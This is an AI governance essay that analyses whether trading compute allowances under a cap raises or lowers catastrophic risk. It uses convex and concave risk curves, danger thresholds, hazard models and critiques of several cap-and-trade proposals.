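If h is convex, each extra FLOP adds more risk than the one before, so a sale to a larger holder adds more risk at the buyer than it removes at the seller. If h is concave, each extra FLOP adds less risk than the one before, and the same sale lowers total risk. If h is a straight line, the sale leaves total risk unchanged.

In this example, ten holders each start with an allowance of 10^25 FLOP. Nine of them sell 5.6 × 10^24 each to the tenth, which ends up with about 6 × 10^25, while the sellers keep 4.4 × 10^24 each. In the table, a risk of 1 is the risk from one holder with 10^25 FLOP.

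| How a holder's risk grows with its compute | Total risk before the trade | Total risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (concave) | 10 | 8.4 |
| In proportion (straight line) | 10 | 10 |
| Square (convex) | 10 | 37.8 |
| Fourth power (very convex) | 10 | 1,296 |

If risk rises with the fourth power of compute, the buyer accounts for more than 99.9% of the risk after the trade, so adding up everyone's risk gives almost the same total as counting only the largest holder's. The largest-run view is therefore close to an extreme case of a convex risk curve, while the total-compute view corresponds to a straight line.

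Persuasion is one of the few dangers for which researchers have measured how a model's ability grows with training compute, and the curve is concave. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.8 points of persuasiveness. At that rate, the trade would make the buyer's model 1.4 points more persuasive and each seller's model 0.6 points less persuasive. Nobody knows the curve for the more frightening dangers.

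A regulator may need to know only whether h is convex or concave. Mathematicians rank distributions by inequality using a test called majorization, based on a running total of the holders' compute, added from largest to smallest. One distribution majorizes another with the same overall total if its running total is never lower. After the trade, the running total starts at 6 × 10^25 and then reaches 6.4 × 10^25, compared with 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 before. Both end at 10^26. By Karamata's inequality, the more unequal distribution carries at least as much total risk if h is convex, and no more if h is concave.

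Every trade that concentrates compute produces a distribution that majorizes the old one, but a series of trades that includes both concentrating and spreading may not. Suppose three firms hold 6, 2 and 2 units, then trade to 5, 5 and 0. The largest holding has shrunk, but the top two firms now hold everything. If each firm's risk grows with the square of its compute, total risk rises from 44 to 50. If it grows with the fourth power, total risk falls from 1,328 to 1,250. The regulator would need to know how fast risk grows with compute to tell whether trades like these raise or lower the total.

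A sale to a smaller firm can also make holdings more unequal. If the company with 6 × 10^25 FLOP sold its whole allowance to one of the small holders, the buyer would have 6.4 × 10^25, more than anyone had before. So the regulator should compare the buyer's holding after the sale with the seller's holding before it, not just the two firms' holdings before the sale.

### A danger that starts at a threshold

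Risk may jump once a model reaches some level of ability, in which case h is neither convex nor concave. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) notes that people often speculate about such jumps but have very little data on AI risk.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once its training run reaches 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and every holder puts its whole allowance into a single run. None of the ten equal holders can reach that threshold before the trade, but the buyer can afterward.

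The comparison changes if, a year later, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold, so that the danger starts at 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. All ten holders would then cross that threshold without the trade, but only the buyer would with it.

| Time from now | Compute needed for the danger | Developers over the line, no trade | Developers over the line, after the trade | Strongest model at today's efficiency, no trade | Strongest model at today's efficiency, after the trade |
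|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 year | 8.3 × 10^24 | 10 | 1 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 1.4 × 10^24 | 10 | 10 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

The trade therefore cuts the number of dangerous developers after a year from ten to one, but makes the strongest model considerably stronger. Without the trade, ten developers with equal allowances would cross the line after about 11 months. The trade delays the nine sellers by only about five months, to about month 16, and the buyer crosses 11 months earlier. If methods improved 2.7-fold a year instead, developers with equal allowances would cross after 19 months and the sellers after 29.

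The reversal doesn't depend on a sharp threshold. Suppose a developer's chance of having a dangerous model follows an S-shaped curve,

chance = x⁴ / (x⁴ + 5⁴)

where x is its compute in units of 10^25 FLOP at today's efficiency. The chance is 50% at the old threshold. At the start, the trade raises the expected number of dangerous developers from 0.02 to 0.7. A year later, it lowers the number from 6.7 to 1.7. An S-shaped curve is convex at the bottom and concave at the top, and better methods carry everyone up it. Concentrating trades thus tend to be worse while most developers are well below the danger and better once most of them are above it.

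### How tight the cap is

With a sharp threshold, the direction in which trades are safer depends on the cap C, the number of holders n and the compute d at which danger starts. If each holder again puts everything into one run, there are three possibilities:

| Size of the cap | With equal holdings | What concentrating trades can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below d | Nobody crosses | Nothing, since even one firm with the whole cap stays below d |
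| Between d and n × d | Nobody crosses | Push one or more firms over the line |
| n × d or more | Everybody crosses | Reduce the number over the line, but not to zero |

In the example, n × d starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the cap, so keeping holdings equal is safer. After 11 months, n × d falls to the cap. From then on, trades that concentrate holdings are safer if the only aim is to have fewer dangerous developers.

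A government can delay that switch by lowering the cap as methods improve. If it cut everyone's allowance to a sixth of its original size after a year, ten equal holders would have 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP each, far below the new threshold of 8.3 × 10^24, but the buyer would have 10^25 and still exceed it. The case for letting one firm buy up allowances is therefore strongest when the cap is already out of date.

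A starting cap below 5 × 10^25 FLOP would make every trade in the example harmless. But a cap on all AI compute could hardly be that low, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had enough inference capacity in autumn 2025 to use that much in five days. Only a cap limited to large training runs could plausibly be low enough, and it would need to keep falling.

Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would partly avoid this problem, since better methods that lower the loss would bring a developer closer to the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think the limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) They worry, among other things, that developers could game it. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would be bad at predicting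 ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

### One strong developer or ten weaker ones

Counting dangerous developers treats them all as equally dangerous, which they probably aren't. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up risks through their hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. If the hazards over some period add up to H, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is

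P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month gives a chance of about 11% over a year. If ten developers each add 1% a month, the chance is 70%.

On these numbers, trading leaves one dangerous developer instead of ten, but whether that lowers risk depends on how steeply hazard rises with compute. The buyer in the example has six times as much compute as each of the ten equal holders would have had. If that makes it ten times as hazardous as one of them, the trade doesn't reduce risk. This break-even point corresponds to a developer's hazard multiplying by about 2.4 each time its compute doubles. If hazard rises faster than that, ten equal developers are safer than one leader, even when all ten are dangerous. Nobody has measured this rate for any catastrophic risk, so people who favour concentration because it leaves fewer dangerous developers are guessing about it.

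Higher levels of compute may also bring worse dangers. Suppose the ability to take over from humans requires 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Ten equal holders would reach it after about 23 months. With trading, the buyer would reach it after 11, before the nine sellers had reached even the lesser danger. The trade would bring the worse danger about a year closer, which is as much time as Larsen and Dean hope to gain from their 15% cap on capabilities research.

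Gan's model includes two kinds of hazard that help explain the disagreement. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it accumulates every month. The trade brings forward step hazard, the main worry of people who hold the largest-run view. It also means that, for a few months, fewer developers have dangerous models in use. Gan's baseline weights the two hazards equally, but that is an assumption.

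After the trade, the buyer is about 17 months ahead of the sellers and could use that time to prepare, whereas ten equal developers would have no such lead. But an allowance market doesn't require the buyer to prepare, and a firm that has just paid for extra compute will want to use it.

### Moving inference to better models

On the total-compute view, it shouldn't matter who holds the allowances, but only if a FLOP of inference does as much at one company as at another. But in Epoch AI's rough formula for the output of an AI workforce, I × T^c, a FLOP of inference (I) does more when the model was trained with more compute (T).

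Suppose c is 1 and each holder uses half its allowance to train a model and half to run it. The amount of AI work a holder produces then grows with the square of its allowance, so the trade raises total output from 10 to 37.8, as in the convex case above, while total compute stays at 10^26 FLOP. One company does nearly all of the work. Even if c is 0.5, total output rises from 10 to 17.4.

Trading allowances can increase the amount of work AI does without raising the cap. Society gains if the extra work is medical research or finding software flaws so that people can fix them. But the increase matters to anyone who supports a cap because they worry about how much work AI takes over.

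If small holders could download the leader's model, they could run it on their own chips and get as much work out of each FLOP as the leader does. Moving inference allowances between companies would then change little, and the main question would be who could buy enough compute to train the next model.

A cap on all AI compute would also cover many companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together have less than half of all AI compute. If they bought everyone else's allowances, their compute would more than double while the total stayed the same. A sale to a frontier developer by a company that uses its chips to recommend videos may matter more than a sale between two leading laboratories, because the first sale turns compute with little catastrophic risk into frontier compute.

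### Research and the leader's pace

Research compute has diminishing returns, which at first seems to make concentration safer. Gan assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so pace grows with the square root of compute. In the example, trading lowers the combined pace of all ten developers from 10 to 8.4, or by 16%. Each seller slows by a third, while the buyer works 2.4 times as fast.

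Which of these changes matters depends on how much the developers share. If they all published their discoveries immediately, each developer's research would help all the others, so their combined effort would matter most and the trade would slow progress slightly. If they kept everything secret, the sellers would spend much of their time rediscovering what the buyer already knew, and the best methods in the world would improve at the buyer's pace. In practice, developers keep a lot secret but also publish, hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so the truth is presumably somewhere in between.

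The diminishing returns may also end if AI systems do most of the research, because a developer can then use its new allowances for research labour as well as experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, six times the compute could then mean six times the pace. The combined pace would stay at 10, without the slight slowdown that made the trade look safer.

The buyer could still pull ahead under a percentage limit on research. With a 15% cap, each of the ten equal holders could use 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for capabilities research. After the trade, the buyer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the total for all ten would still be 1.5 × 10^25. Lifland and colleagues mention absolute limits as an alternative. A limit of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP per developer would keep the buyer's capabilities research at its old level however many allowances it bought, and the buyer would have to use the rest of its compute to serve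 customers or do safety work.

### Easier supervision and more concentrated power

A few large projects are easier to monitor than many small ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that large data centres are easier to detect than small ones, cost more to build and are less common. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide.

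However, selling allowances doesn't move any chips, so the buyer could rent the sellers' data centres and inspectors would have just as many buildings to visit. A sale is more likely to reduce that number if the buyer uses the allowances for a large training run than for inference, which is easier to spread over many sites. The nine sellers still have enough compute to cross the danger line within 16 months, so inspectors can't ignore them for long.

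Fewer developers also make it easier to agree on a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that as powerful AI spreads, more people can develop frontier AI and a coordinated pause becomes harder. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of keeping a promise to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 60%.

The number of developers also matters if a government limits risk company by company. One option Lifland and colleagues suggest is a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. In their example, three frontier companies each add about 1% risk a month. Ten companies under the same limit could add up to 10% a month, so the limit would have to fall to 0.3% to keep the total the same. If the regulator didn't lower the limit, a dispersing trade (a sale to a smaller holder) that created another frontier company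 would raise the total risk.

Competition gives another reason to prefer fewer developers. In Gan's model, a developer that speeds up gets a better chance of winning the market but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe hurts its rivals too. If adding developers leaves the industry's total hazard at a given research effort unchanged, each one bears a smaller part of the danger and races harder. If each new developer adds its own hazard, each may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes towards speed. A dispersing trade under a fixed cap makes a similar split.

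In Gan's baseline, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all followed a common rule on research, it would take 69 months. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and several other inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumes others. Still, the gap is so large that an enforceable rule on research would probably slow the race far more than merging a few competitors would.

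When trading leaves fewer developers, each has more power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competition between AI developers and the centralization of power as separate risks. Such trading could easily reduce the risk from competition while increasing the risk from centralized power. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over large amounts of compute could entrench inequality or help governments suppress dissent.

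The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, from July 2026, makes a strong case for dispersal. It argues that even if a company made superintelligent AI safe, a tiny group of people, or perhaps one person, could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, which would be long enough to take over the world. The plan would instead let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

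The plan would combine dispersed allowances with making all AI research public and delaying superintelligence until 2040. Gan's model supports this combination. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger that its research added, so they would slow down as if they had a common rule. Gan cautions that publication takes time in practice, that companies would keep some research private and that foreign rivals could use what they read. Dispersing allowances without making research public would keep the race that Gan fears and lose much of the benefit.

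Pooling allowances for one shared run, as in the "CERN for AI" that Sastry and colleagues discuss, makes the largest run bigger, as selling them does, but it can leave several partners in control of the resulting model.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

The multiplier in Christoph's scheme rewards safeguards, but it doesn't depend directly on the size of the run, so it does little to stop one developer from buying everyone else's permits.

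Suppose all ten developers in the worked example start with permits for 10^25 FLOP and a multiplier of 1. The buyer then increases its total permits to 6 × 10^25 FLOP and improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 0.5. It can now do a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the danger threshold. If the safeguards work, the risk of misuse may be acceptable, but they are much less reassuring if the danger comes from an ability nobody has seen before.

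Evaluators might give larger runs a higher multiplier because more capable models are easier to misuse, and this would discourage concentration somewhat. Christoph could also build size into the formula. Suppose the multiplier were the size of the run divided by 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need permits for 10^25, but a run of 6 × 10^25 would need permits for 3.6 × 10^26, more than the whole cap. Even a developer that bought every permit could train only up to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, though, that protection would last about three months unless the regulator tightened the formula.

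A separate limit on run size, like the one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would be simpler, since holders could trade permits freely as long as no run exceeded the limit.

If developers split their work into smaller runs to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs, that is a partial success on the largest-run view, because several small runs are less likely than one big run to produce an unprecedented ability. On the research-compute view, this is a serious loophole, because a developer can learn a lot from many small runs without needing a permit for any of them.

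The scheme is therefore a reasonable way to reward safeguards, but if the largest-run view is right, it would be unsafe without a limit on the size of a run. It also leaves out inference, so it doesn't limit the number of copies in use. Someone who holds the total-compute view would have much more reason to object to what the cap doesn't cover than to the trading, which should concern them little.

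### Bornstein and Bedi's inference allowances

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, expect the companies with the most computing power to reach human-level general AI first, and ask whether anyone could then regulate or stop such a company. But their scheme caps only inference for consumers, so the largest company could train a model of any size without buying allowances. On the largest-run view, the scheme offers no protection. It also leaves experiments and internal use of AI uncapped, so it does not limit research compute.

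Trading allowances makes more sense on the total-compute view, though trades can change the total. Because the allowances are in units of power, one that covered 10^24 FLOP for the seller covers only 5 × 10^23 for a buyer whose chips need twice as much power per FLOP. A sale to a company with more efficient chips has the opposite effect. A government that wanted to limit the amount of work AI does would need to issue the allowances in FLOP.

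Their text and algebra also imply different trades. In the text, small, efficient companies sell spare allowances to larger, less efficient ones, which would concentrate consumer inference. In the algebra, a company's best amount of compute doesn't depend on its original allowance, so companies with the same costs and returns would end up using the same amount. An incumbent that started with a large allowance would sell some of it to smaller rivals, making holdings more equal.

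Real companies differ, and competition for the market gives leading developers a reason to pay more for allowances than the algebra suggests. AI 2027, published in 2025, predicted that compute use would concentrate in the leading AI companies even without a market in allowances. A regulator therefore probably couldn't rely on trading to spread compute across companies.

Letting companies save unused allowances, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, is mostly harmless for consumer inference, since a company that saved up could only serve more customers later. The same rule would be much riskier in a training cap. A developer allowed 10^25 FLOP a year could save for five years and then do a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP without buying any allowances, using methods that had improved by then. A training cap with this feature would have to limit saving as well as trading.
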